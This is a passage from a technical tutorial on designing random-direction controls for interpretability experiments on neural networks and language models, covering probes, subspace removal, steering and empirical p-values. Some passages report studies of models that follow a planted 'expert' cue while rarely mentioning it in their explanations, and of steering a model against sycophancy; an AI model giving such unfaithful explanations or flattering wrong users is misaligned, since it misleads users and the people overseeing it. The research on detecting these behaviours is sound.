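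The full pattern is also impossible for a language model that predicts words, because K equally separated points need K − 1 dimensions, and BERT chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces with 768 dimensions. Neural collapse is more plausible in a model trained further to choose between two or three answers, such as the inference models, but the experiments on those models did not measure it.

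### Many neurons with the same information

Random sets of neurons can also succeed because many neurons carry the same information. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained linear probes on random subsets of neurons from the last layer before the output in image networks. Their main example is a ResNet50 with 2,048 neurons in that layer, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. A probe on a random 20% of the neurons, about 410, came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer when classifying CIFAR-10 images.

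They drew five subsets at each size and found little difference between subsets of the same size, which they took as evidence that the redundancy extends across the whole layer. Much smaller subsets may not be as consistent. For random directions, the beta formula gives a relative spread of about 6% when 410 of 2,048 dimensions remain and about 82% when three remain.

How many neurons a probe needs depends on the task. The table shows the smallest share of ResNet50's neurons, among the sizes tested, that kept at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

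| Task | Classes | Share of neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50% |
| Flowers | 102 | 80% |

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the last two tasks need more neurons because they have more classes. The width of the layer matters too. When they trained a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer, a probe needed over 90% of them to come close to full accuracy.

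Nanda and colleagues also compared random neurons with random projections, made by multiplying the representation by a matrix of normally distributed numbers. Over five seeds, the random projections did significantly worse. On average, random neurons and random directions keep the same share of a vector's squared length, so the geometry above does not predict this gap. They conclude that subsets of the network's own neurons preserve something useful that arbitrary mixtures do not. The comparison doesn't rule out that the new probes were also harder to train on the projected data.

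These experiments used new probes, but Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested frozen heads in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They kept a random subset of final-layer neurons, set the others to zero and retrained nothing. They drew 500 subsets of each size on three tasks. The tasks were telling odd from even handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

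Above a certain size, a random subset of the final layer's neurons did about as well as a complete network with the same number of neurons in its final layer. The threshold was about 50 of 512 neurons for the digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. Larger subsets classified nearly all the training images correctly, and a linear map could reconstruct the whole layer from them with only small errors that were uncorrelated between neurons. Doimo and colleagues call these subsets clones because each is a slightly noisy copy of the same representation.

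Below the threshold, accuracy fell faster and the reconstruction errors became large and correlated, because the remaining neurons missed features that the task needed. Three dimensions out of 1,024 are far below any of these thresholds. Redundancy between neurons therefore explains why a network tolerates losing most of a layer, but three random neurons can't reliably replace the layer, and when they occasionally succeed, it depends on which three were drawn.

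Doimo and colleagues also estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of each representation, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how it varies. It was 2 for the digits, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100, several times smaller than the thresholds. A low intrinsic dimension makes it possible to succeed with few neurons, but randomly chosen neurons carry overlapping information and miss some of what is needed, so it takes many more of them than the intrinsic dimension.

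Clones formed only when the network reached zero training error and training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-10, one network reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and its random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons did so over the next 20 epochs. Without weight decay, the same architecture did not develop clones. ResNet50 on ImageNet did not develop them either, even with its final layer widened to 8,192 neurons, and it still misclassified about 8% of the training images. Half of that layer, 4,096 neurons, could not reconstruct the rest the way a subset could in the smaller tasks.

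This is consistent with the finding that 20% of ResNet50's neurons are nearly enough, because the tests differed. Nanda and colleagues trained new probes, mostly on tasks with far fewer classes than ImageNet, while Doimo and colleagues used the original head on the original 1,000-class task. A layer can have much more spare capacity for sorting ten kinds of object than for sorting a thousand. Researchers can't apply a redundancy estimate from one task or method to another, even within the same network.

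### Text embeddings and language models

More recent work finds the same dependence on the task in language models. Most of it concerns *text embeddings*, vectors that represent whole sentences or documents for uses such as search. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, cut down the embeddings of gte-Qwen2, a model with 3,584 dimensions. These are its average scores out of 100 when they kept randomly chosen coordinates:

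| Coordinates kept | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.87 | 24.70 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 85.42 | 55.33 | 5.02 |
| 64 | 86.84 | 67.13 | 54.98 |
| 512 | 87.00 | 68.15 | 67.43 |
| 3,584 | 87.15 | 68.40 | 69.22 |

Eight coordinates, about 0.2% of the total, are almost enough for classification but nearly useless for retrieval (finding the right document among many). Most of the five classification tasks have only two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive, while retrieval depends on small differences between many documents.

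Tsukagoshi and Sasano explain the difference partly by intrinsic dimension, which they estimate at about 22 for gte-Qwen2's classification embeddings and 32 to 36 for its retrieval embeddings. But clustering has the lowest value, about 11, and still loses more performance than classification when few coordinates remain. Classification may lose less partly because a new classifier is trained at each size and can adapt to whichever coordinates remain, while retrieval compares the shortened vectors directly.

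They apparently used one random set of coordinates per size and task. They also tested the first coordinates in the vector, which gives a rough second draw. For classification, the two choices differed by 3.5 points with two coordinates and by 0.3 with eight. These are averages over five tasks, so individual tasks may have varied more. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) later cut patent embeddings to their first 64 dimensions. One model kept 80.4% of its full retrieval performance and another kept 62.5%, so redundancy also differs between models on the same task.

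*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) repeated each random removal ten times for six embedding models and 26 tasks. Removing half the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10% on average, and results varied little across the ten draws. The beta formula gives similarly small variation for random directions when 512 of 1,024 remain. The retained share of any fixed vector's squared length then has a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points around 50%.

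They doubt that redundancy is the cause. As two models trained, the correlations between dimensions weakened, but the share of performance retained after halving the number of dimensions hardly changed. They propose instead that many dimensions lower performance, so random removal discards harmful dimensions along with helpful ones. In E5-large, for example, 430 of the 1,024 dimensions each raised the average classification score when removed individually.

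These individual effects are very small, with E5-large scoring between about 0.7140 and 0.7146 whichever single dimension was removed. Even if every dimension had a negligible effect, chance alone would make many look harmful. The evidence from training is also limited, because halving the vectors left performance at roughly 98% to 102% of the original throughout, so any effect of weaker correlations could only have been small. The experiments show that halving an embedding is usually safe, but they do not establish why.

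Takeshita and colleagues also tested two text-generating models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with frozen heads. They deleted the first or last half of the final representation, along with the matching weights in the layer that turns it into words. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.1% to about 58%, and Qwen's fell from 71.8% to 70.9%. On GSM8K, school mathematics problems that require written solutions, both models fell from about 76% to below 5%. The model uses the damaged representation for every word of a written solution, so one early mistake can ruin the rest.

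A third result, on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, shows how a broken model can appear intact. Llama scored 51.87 before the cut and 50.07 after it, which Takeshita and colleagues count as keeping 96.5% of its performance. But Qwen also scored 50.07 after the cut, and both models got that score whichever half was removed. About half of the test's questions have no answer in the passage, so 50.07 is probably the score for calling every question unanswerable. The biased head in the two-class example similarly scores 50% by giving the same answer to everything. If a control reports only accuracy, this can look like retained ability, so it helps to check how often the model gives each answer.

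### Outlier dimensions

The calculations so far assume random directions, so they apply equally to any vector of a given length. If a draw instead selects coordinates (single neurons), the variation between draws depends on how evenly the important vector μ is spread over them. If all 1,024 entries of μ had the same magnitude, any three neurons would hold exactly 3/1,024 of its squared length. If the entries resembled random normal numbers, the share held by three neurons would vary about as much as the share held by three random directions.

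A few dominant entries make the results of coordinate draws vary much more. Suppose one neuron accounts for half of μ's squared length and the other entries look like draws from a normal distribution. In the two-class example without a bias, only about one in 341 draws of three neurons includes the dominant neuron, and that draw scores almost 100%. The median draw scores about 75%. A researcher could run 50 draws without ever including the dominant neuron. If the researcher removed 100 random neurons instead, about one draw in ten would include it. Three random directions would give the same results as before, with a median of 83%.

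Language models contain such *outlier dimensions*, coordinates with values far from the rest. The related term *massive activations* refers to individual values in a representation that are enormously larger than the others. Takeshita and colleagues cite Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), who found that a few dimensions in the weights of pre-trained language models have abnormally high or low values. They also found that deleting these dimensions can severely damage performance, even though the models still work after many other deletions.

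Outliers do not always matter this much. Takeshita and colleagues looked for them in the average embedding of each of six models, using a cutoff of three standard deviations, and found between 1 and 32 per model. They removed these coordinates and compared the result with ten runs in which they removed the same number of ordinary ones. In five of the models, retrieval performance was almost the same either way.

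The exception was E5-Mistral, which has 32 outliers among its 4,096 dimensions. Removing them gave a retrieval score of 0.651, against an average of 0.626 for the ordinary removals. The researchers considered this gap too small to explain why embeddings still work after losing half their dimensions, but it is about 40 times the standard deviation across random draws (0.0006). A random set of 32 coordinates drawn from the whole vector would contain at least one outlier about 22% of the time, so some draws could behave quite differently from the others. Because the outliers lowered performance, a draw that removed them could look unusually harmless.

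With random directions, the result no longer depends on hitting or missing a single neuron, but an outlier coordinate can still distort it. Suppose that in the two-class example every representation also has a constant value of 60 on one coordinate to which the head gives no weight. Projecting onto three random directions mixes this constant into the score, because the projections of two perpendicular vectors are generally not perpendicular. This adds an offset, typically about 2, which is as large as the bias in the earlier example, but its size and sign change with every draw. At the median value of B, an offset of typical size lowers accuracy from 83% to about 59%, while a draw with almost no offset stays at 83%. A frozen head can't adjust its bias to cancel the offset, as a newly trained probe would.

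## What the random draws must match

The result of a random control depends on how many directions it removes. Two runs of the same experiment on BERT reached different conclusions for this reason. Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions that encode fine-grained part-of-speech tags, which, for example, separate singular from plural nouns. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 12.31%, while removing 585 random directions left it at 56.47%, so they concluded that BERT uses the tags. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) ran for longer and removed 765 directions. Accuracy was 14.6% after removing the tag directions and 4.86% after removing random ones. By the same decision rule, this run gave no evidence that BERT uses the tags.

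The feature's result hardly differed between the two runs, but the control fell by more than 50 points. Removing 585 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves 183 dimensions, while removing 765 leaves three. When BERT's head receives only zeros, it scores 4.67%, presumably by giving the same common word every time, so a control at 4.86% could hardly fall further.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to random factors in INLP, such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds it needs. These factors explain why they removed more directions, but the verdict changed because of how the control used the number of directions removed.

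### Count and rank

Elazar and colleagues matched the control to the feature by the number of directions removed, assuming that each round of INLP lowers the data's *rank*, the number of independent dimensions it occupies, by the number of labels. The reproduction measured the rank and found that it fell much less, because many of the probes' directions were redundant. Independent random vectors are not redundant in this way, so each one removes a full dimension until none are left.

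These are the reproduction's results for INLP, with accuracy in per cent:

| Word to predict | Feature | Directions | Fall in rank | Dimensions left by random removal | After feature removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Dependency labels | 779 | 629 | 0 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Visible | Fine-grained tags | 765 | 617 | 3 | 14.6 | 4.86 |
| Visible | Coarse tags | 240 | 198 | 528 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
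| Hidden | Dependency labels | 738 | 425 | 30 | 16.96 | 9.24 |
| Hidden | Fine-grained tags | 900 | 440 | 0 | 13.94 | 4.67 |
| Hidden | Coarse tags | 240 | 210 | 528 | 33.29 | 54.29 |

In all four rows where random removal did more damage, it left at most 30 dimensions, while feature removal left well over 100.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues do not report the rank after random removal, so the figures for dimensions left are 768 minus the number of directions removed, with a minimum of zero. These figures can be checked against the reported average cosine similarity between the representations before and after removal. The cosine between h and its projection Ph equals the length of Ph divided by the length of h, so its square is the share of squared length that survives. With 30 of 768 dimensions left, the cosine should be about √(30/768), or 0.20, and the reported value is 0.19. With 528 left,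 it should be 0.83, which matches the reported value. For the two controls that should leave no dimensions, the reported values are −0.04 and −0.03. A projection cannot produce a negative cosine, so these values must come from rounding errors in vectors that should be zero.

The two teams' results also allow a rough estimate of how a rank-matched control would have scored. Removing 440 random directions from the hidden-word representations would leave 328 dimensions. Random removal that left 93 dimensions scored 24.69% in the original experiment, and random removal that left 528 scored 54.29% in the reproduction. A matched control should score between these, well above the 13.94% that remained after feature removal. The same range applies to the dependency labels with the word hidden. For fine-grained tags with the word visible, the matched control would keep 151 dimensions, not far below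 the 183 that gave 56.47% in the original. In each case the feature would probably count as used, so the reversal is weak evidence about BERT.

To match by rank, the random projection should keep exactly as many dimensions as the feature's projection, a number given by the sum of the diagonal entries of the feature's projection matrix. Measuring the rank of the projected data is less reliable. In one case in the reproduction, the measured rank rose by 17 after a projection, which is impossible in exact arithmetic. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection removed noise. A more likely cause is that the software treats very small dimensions as zero and sets the cutoff relative to the largest one. Removing a dominant direction lowers the cutoff, so some dimensions that were below it are then counted.

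### Mean projection and LEACE

Matching by rank makes the comparison fair, but a control with 151 of 768 dimensions is still badly damaged. It is better to remove the feature by projecting out fewer directions. *Mean projection* computes one direction per label, the average representation of the words with that label minus the average of all the others, and projects out all of these directions at once. The labels then have the same average representation. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues developed, also works from the labels in a single step and provably removes all linear information about them.

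Both methods need 45 directions for the 45 fine-grained tags. They remove the feature nearly as well as 765 directions from INLP do. A new probe for the tags scored 16.66% after mean projection and 16.28% after LEACE, compared with 13.22% for always guessing the most common tag and about 90% before removal. The effect on word prediction was much clearer:

| Feature removed, word visible | Mean projection | Its random control | LEACE | Its random control |
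|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (41 directions) | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine-grained tags (45) | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse tags (12) | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

The untouched model scores 94.12%, so the random removals lower its score by less than half a point. With the word hidden, the gaps for fine-grained tags are similar in proportion, at 34.20% against 56.69% for mean projection and 37.60% against 56.58% for LEACE.

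Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run for each result. This matters little for the random controls, because a random subspace that keeps 723 of 768 dimensions keeps almost the same share of any vector on every draw, with a relative spread of about 1.3% by the beta formula. The averages used by mean projection are less stable, since a few extreme representations can shift them, especially for rare labels.

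### The size of a removal

Two interventions can remove the same number of dimensions but very different shares of a representation. After mean projection removed the fine-grained tags, the average cosine with the original representation was 0.80. Squaring this gives 0.64, so the 45 removed directions held about 36% of the squared length of a typical representation. Forty-five random directions hold 45/768, or about 6%.

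Removing the feature's directions therefore took away about six times as much squared length as the control did. The 28-point accuracy gap shows that these directions matter more than typical ones, but not that they matter more than other directions that hold 36% of the squared length. The frozen head might do badly whenever that much is removed.

The label check from *Amnesic Probing* suggests that mean projection destroyed little that a retrained layer could use, apart from the tags. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the true tags back and retrained the final layer, accuracy rose to about 96.8% after either mean projection or LEACE, compared with 92.23% after INLP. Elazar and colleagues had found that supplying labels to an undamaged model raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so 96.8% is close to a full recovery. But retraining also lets the layer adjust to smaller inputs, so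 the check can't measure how much of the frozen head's drop came from their size.

Random directions control for the size of an intervention only if the representations vary as much along them as along the feature's directions. Whether they do depends on where the random directions come from.

### Isotropic directions and single neurons

The beta formula applies to random directions that are *isotropic*, meaning equally likely to point anywhere. A random k-dimensional subspace is built by drawing k of these directions and making them perpendicular to one another. This procedure uses no information about the network except the layer's width.

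If removing a feature does no more damage than removing the same number of isotropic random directions, the loss of dimensions alone can explain the damage. But doing more damage than isotropic directions is only weak evidence that the feature matters. In a wide layer, an isotropic direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, and it usually has only a small component along the directions where the representations vary most. Removing other kinds of direction, also unrelated to the feature, could therefore do more damage than removing isotropic ones.

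Random neurons are the natural comparison for a claim about particular neurons because, unlike isotropic random directions, they align with the network's own axes. If a study finds ten neurons that seem to matter for refusals, repeating the intervention on random sets of ten other neurons from the same layer shows whether those ten are unusual. A few outlier neurons can dominate a layer, so it helps to record whether a draw includes one, or to choose control neurons whose activity varies about as much as that of the neurons under study.

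### Directions that follow the activations

Representations usually vary mostly along relatively few directions, and a covariance-matched draw favours those directions. The *covariance* matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. If L is a matrix for which LLᵀ = Σ, multiplying L by a vector of standard normal numbers gives a random vector with covariance Σ, which the researcher then scales to length one. Alternatively, the researcher can take the top few *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which the representations vary most, and combine them with random weights.

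This choice changed the conclusion of a series of experiments on the language model GPT-2. The experiments pushed a representation along some direction and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. Several involved *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rebuild each representation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. The rebuilt representation is never exact. Earlier work had found that replacing the original with the rebuilt version changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving the original the same distance in an isotropic direction, and had described these errors as pathological.

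Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with better random directions. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after each push, using about 2 million tokens of web text. They made each covariance-matched direction by generating two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real representations and subtracting one from the other, which cancels the mean. For another baseline, they subtracted one real representation of unrelated text from another.

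Both baselines disturbed the model more than isotropic directions did, with nearly the same results. Compared with these baselines, the autoencoder's errors no longer looked pathological, although how closely they matched varied between layers. The autoencoders' learned directions all had a larger effect than isotropic directions, but only some had a larger effect than the covariance-matched ones, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many directions it used at a time.

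Lee and Heimersheim also found a fault in an earlier covariance-matched baseline, which pushed each representation x towards a random target t, along t − x. That direction contains −x, so the push partly erases the original representation. This push disturbed the model more than one along the difference between two random targets, whether the targets were generated or real. A fair control for a feature direction therefore shouldn't include the original representation unless the feature direction does too.

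These results are averages over many tokens in one small model. The difference between isotropic and covariance-matched directions was less clear in the individual curves that Lee and Heimersheim examined.

### When covariance-matched draws all look alike

Matching random directions to the covariance can make the baseline too hard to beat. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, used covariance-matched random directions to test whether a direction lies inside a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. The test compares the fraction of the direction's length that falls inside the subspace with the same fraction for random directions. In OLMo-3, the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.26. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, so a direction would need to lie almost entirely inside the subspace to stand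 out. For a related test based on cosines between pairs of directions, the 95th percentile was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The cause was a few coordinates with very large variance. One coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen's representations and another held 32% in Llama's, compared with 1.4% for the largest in OLMo. Covariance-matched draws nearly all pointed towards the dominant coordinate, so they appeared to lie in any subspace that had a component along it.

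The *participation ratio* gives advance warning of this problem. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio (PR) of a covariance matrix Σ is the square of the sum of its eigenvalues λᵢ, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of dimensions d when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 when all the variance lies along one direction. The typical squared cosine between two covariance-matched draws is about 1/PR. This is because, for two independent vectors x and y with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of (x·y)² is the sum of the λᵢ², and the average squared length of each vector is the sum of the λᵢ.

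Reblitz-Richardson measured participation ratios of 43 in OLMo, 1.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen on the data for this test. Typical cosines between draws, ignoring sign, would then be about 0.15 in OLMo and 0.8 in Llama, and the draws in Qwen would be practically identical. Reblitz-Richardson documents the failure in tests of projections and cosines and did not use this control in the removal experiments, but the same arithmetic applies to interventions. If all the draws point the same way, removing a hundred of them one at a time repeats a single experiment a hundred times, and the narrow spread of results would look like precision.

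The main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the directions and the control. This raised the participation ratio to 39 in Qwen and 89 in Llama. An alternative is to project out every coordinate that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. The two remedies gave conflicting results on whether the refusal direction lies in the moral subspace. After standardising, the refusal direction scored 0.20, above the controls' 0.10. After projecting out the large coordinates, it scored 0.21, below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that in such a case no adjustment to the control is enough, and that the test has to be run at another position in the text or with another prompt format.

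A covariance-matched control can also fail without an outlier coordinate. At the token where OLMo begins its reply, no coordinate dominated, but the participation ratio was only 14.7. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson projected each known moral direction onto a subspace built from the others. The known directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. Because the test failed on known moral directions at this position, it can't show that the refusal direction is not moral there. Removal experiments would have a similar problem, since taking out 45 covariance-matched directions at such a position would probably remove most of the variance. Researchers should therefore compare the number of directions with the participation ratio as well as with d.

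### Other directions from the same dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions, and researchers often pick one and claim that it controls a behaviour. The obvious test is to compare it with the directions they did not pick. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) makes this comparison for features meant to stop language models from revealing personal data.

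They trained three models on invented medical notes that ended with a patient's name, identification number, telephone number and email address. For each model, layer and type of data, they chose the dictionary feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct data. The intervention subtracted twice the feature's contribution from the representation at every token where the feature was active. Subtracting it once would have been enough to remove the feature.

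The first control replaced the feature's direction with an isotropic random one but kept the size of the change at each token. Within each run, the random direction stayed the same from token to token, as the feature's direction does. Judged only by the fall in log-probability, 17 of the 36 combinations appeared successful. Only one also passed when Lee and colleagues required a clear change in the ranking of the correct tokens and effects at least five times those of the isotropic control.

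An isotropic direction might disturb a model merely because it points somewhere the representations never go. The second control therefore used 20 other directions from the same dictionary, with the same tokens and sizes of change. The results below are for patients' names. Each value is the change in the average log-probability of the correct name, so a more negative number means stronger suppression:

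| Model and layer | Selected feature | Isotropic directions, mean | Dictionary directions, mean ± standard deviation | Dictionary directions stronger than the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 ± 0.014 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 ± 0.30 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 ± 3.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 ± 6.38 | 20 of 20 |

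In Llama's layer 8, the selected feature had more than twice the effect of isotropic directions, but most of the other dictionary directions had even larger effects. Researchers using only the isotropic control would have credited the feature with an effect that is ordinary for this dictionary. Researchers testing a single dictionary direction would also have had a 30% chance of drawing one of the six that were weaker than the feature. In layer 16, the feature's effect was about 150 times the average of the dictionary directions, and both controls lead to the same conclusion.

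A dictionary control has two weaknesses. First, some of the other directions may also carry information about names, and a strong result from one of those would not be evidence against the selected feature. Second, the selected feature was active at every token intervened on, but Lee and colleagues chose the control features without regard to whether they were active there. The GPT-2 experiments showed that subtracting something a representation contains is not the same as pushing it in a new direction. Drawing controls only from features active at the same tokens would make the comparison closer.

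### Directions refitted on scrambled labels

A direction's effect can also come from the way researchers found it. Any procedure that fits a direction to a network's representations tends to pick up their dominant patterns, whatever the labels are. To test for this, researchers scramble the labels, rerun the procedure and intervene on the direction it produces. This direction comes from the same inputs and fitting method, but any connection it has with the feature should be accidental.

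Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a case where this control changed the conclusion. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The study examined whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

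In the strongest case, a direction fitted to predict which option the cue named did so with an R² of 0.95. Intervening on that direction had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry, for all three random seeds. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with changes of similar size, so at most 39% of the effect was specific to the correct labels. The geometric control alone would have supported the claim that the explanation used the cue.

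However, scrambling the labels does not guarantee that the resulting direction is unrelated to the original. If the two directions are close, the scrambled one may reproduce the effect because it still contains the feature. A report of a result like 61% to 76% should therefore include the cosine between them.

### Matching the size of a steering change

Researchers who steer a model usually give every direction the same length, but Eftekharizadeh found that directions of equal length do not always change the representations by the same amount. For example, an intervention that replaces the component along a direction makes a large change only if the representations have a large component there. In a fourth model, one intervention beat its scrambled control, but the two changed the representations by different amounts, so the choice of direction may not explain the gap. Eftekharizadeh recommends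 reporting how much each intervention actually changes the representations.

Even changes of equal length may not be comparable, because later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matched directions by their effect on unrelated prompts, adjusting the multiple c for each direction v until the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions on those prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11.

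For small changes, this divergence is approximately

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F, the Fisher information, describes how quickly the model's predictions change in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, matching them requires half the multiple. The effect on the behaviour of interest is approximately c(v·g), where the vector g describes how the behaviour score responds to small changes. Solving the first equation for c and substituting it gives

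effect ≈ √(2κ) (v·g) / √(vᵀFv).

With κ fixed, a direction scores highly only if it changes the behaviour a lot relative to the general disturbance it causes. If directions are matched by length instead, the general disturbance can vary, so a feature can beat a random direction merely because it disturbs everything more.

The prompts used for matching must be unrelated to the behaviour, or matching would also equalise the effect that the researchers want to compare. Removing a direction involves no scaling factor to adjust, so researchers can instead choose random directions whose removal takes away a share of the variance similar to that of the tested direction, or at least report both shares.

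### Three kinds of draw on one steering direction

Luo and colleagues used this matching to compare three kinds of random direction in a single experiment. They steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 to make it less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They used 128 pairs of examples, each with one example of the wanted behaviour and one of the unwanted behaviour. The steering direction was the average difference between the representations of the two examples in a pair, scaled to length one. It raised the model's preference for the wanted answer by 4.23 on a logit scale.

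The controls were isotropic directions, random mixtures of the top eight principal components, and directions recomputed from the same pairs after swapping the two members of each pair at random. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference, so this is a form of label scrambling. There were 320 draws of each kind:

| Random directions | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering direction |
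|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Random sign swaps | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 |

The steering direction passed the comparison of average effects against the first two controls but not against the sign swaps. Its p-value against the sign swaps, corrected for testing three controls, was 0.0156, above the limit of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. It also failed a separate test of the examples that responded worst, against all three controls, but they do not know how often this second test would detect a real effect.

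The last column helps explain the order, because random directions more closely aligned with the steering direction tended to have larger effects. Among the sign-swapped directions, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94. All four draws that had larger effects than the steering direction had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were close to the same direction.

The principal components also retained much of the steering direction. For a random mixture of eight perpendicular directions, the variance of its cosine with the steering direction is one eighth of the share of the steering direction's squared length that lies in their span. The variance here was 0.338², so that share was 8 × 0.338², or about 91%. These draws are therefore harder to beat than isotropic ones, partly because many of them contain some of the feature.

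It may seem surprising that random swaps leave so much alignment, since positive and negative differences should cancel. They do cancel on average, but so does everything else. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, u the steering direction and n the number of pairs. After random swaps, the component of the average along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the square root of the average square. The length of the whole average is typically rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Scaling to length one divides the first by the second, and √n drops out. The typical cosine is

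A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

Adding more pairs therefore does not reduce the alignment, which depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference. In this experiment A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of data, model and layer, the standard deviation of the cosine was at least 0.44, although all 21 came from two related series of Qwen models. Researchers can calculate A and the cosines from stored representations without running the model again.

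Luo and colleagues point out that the sign-swap test is still valid despite this alignment. If the two members of each pair are interchangeable, the original direction is one more pattern of signs, and the p-value is correct. But failing the test doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant, because the control contains a good deal of the feature. Passing the isotropic test also doesn't show that the chosen direction is special, since draws with a cosine of only about 0.3 to it had 73% of its effect.

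Balanced swaps, in which exactly half of the pairs are swapped, should reduce the overlap because any component that is the same in every pair cancels, leaving only the differences between pairs. Luo and colleagues used balanced swaps in a later experiment, with a direction that makes a model continue English text in French as a positive control. The direction passed against all three kinds of draw in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the full test can be passed. They did not measure how much alignment the balanced swaps retained. The passes also depended heavily on the assumption that the pairs were interchangeable, and the direction no longer passed in an analysis that allowed a modest departure from this assumption.

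None of these controls can establish that a direction has the effect it is named for. Luo and colleagues tested the anti-sycophancy directions in Qwen and DeepSeek on 64 facts, with users who were wrong and users who were right. Steering helped on both measures in both models when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and measure, it also made the model do worse when the user was right, as one would expect from a direction that makes a model contradict people. A comparison with random directions could not have revealed this, because a direction for contradiction would beat them too.

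### Choosing the draw

Several kinds of draw may be needed for one experiment, because each rules out a different explanation for the feature's effect.

| Claim to be tested | Random draws | What to match or report |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the feature does more damage than losing the same number of dimensions | Isotropic subspaces | Rank of the projection |
| The feature matters more than other directions with as much activity | Covariance-matched directions, or mixtures of top principal components | Share of variance removed; participation ratio; cosine with the feature |
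| These neurons matter more than others in the layer | Random sets of neurons | Number of neurons, their variance and any outliers |
| This dictionary feature matters more than the rest of the dictionary | Other directions from the same dictionary, preferably active ones | Tokens changed and size of change at each |
| The effect comes from the feature's labels, not from the fitting procedure | Directions refitted on scrambled labels or balanced sign swaps | Size of change; cosine with the original direction |
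| Steering changes this behaviour more than it disturbs the model in general | Any of the directions above | KL divergence on unrelated prompts |

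## How many random draws are enough

If a feature's directions behave exactly like random ones, the feature will still beat a single random draw half the time. It will beat all m draws with probability 1/(m + 1), because each of the m + 1 results is equally likely to be the best. Beating all of 19 draws is therefore much stronger evidence than beating one, since such a feature would do so only 5% of the time.

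### The empirical p-value

A feature does not have to beat every draw. Let b be the number of draws, out of m, with an effect at least as large as the feature's. The *empirical p-value* is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive this formula as follows. Suppose that a share q of all possible random draws would match or beat the feature. If the feature behaves like a random draw, q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a given q, b follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over q gives

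∫₀¹ C(m, b) qᵇ (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵇ dq = 1/(m + 1)

for every b from 0 to m. All m + 1 values of b are equally likely, so the chance of getting b or fewer is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

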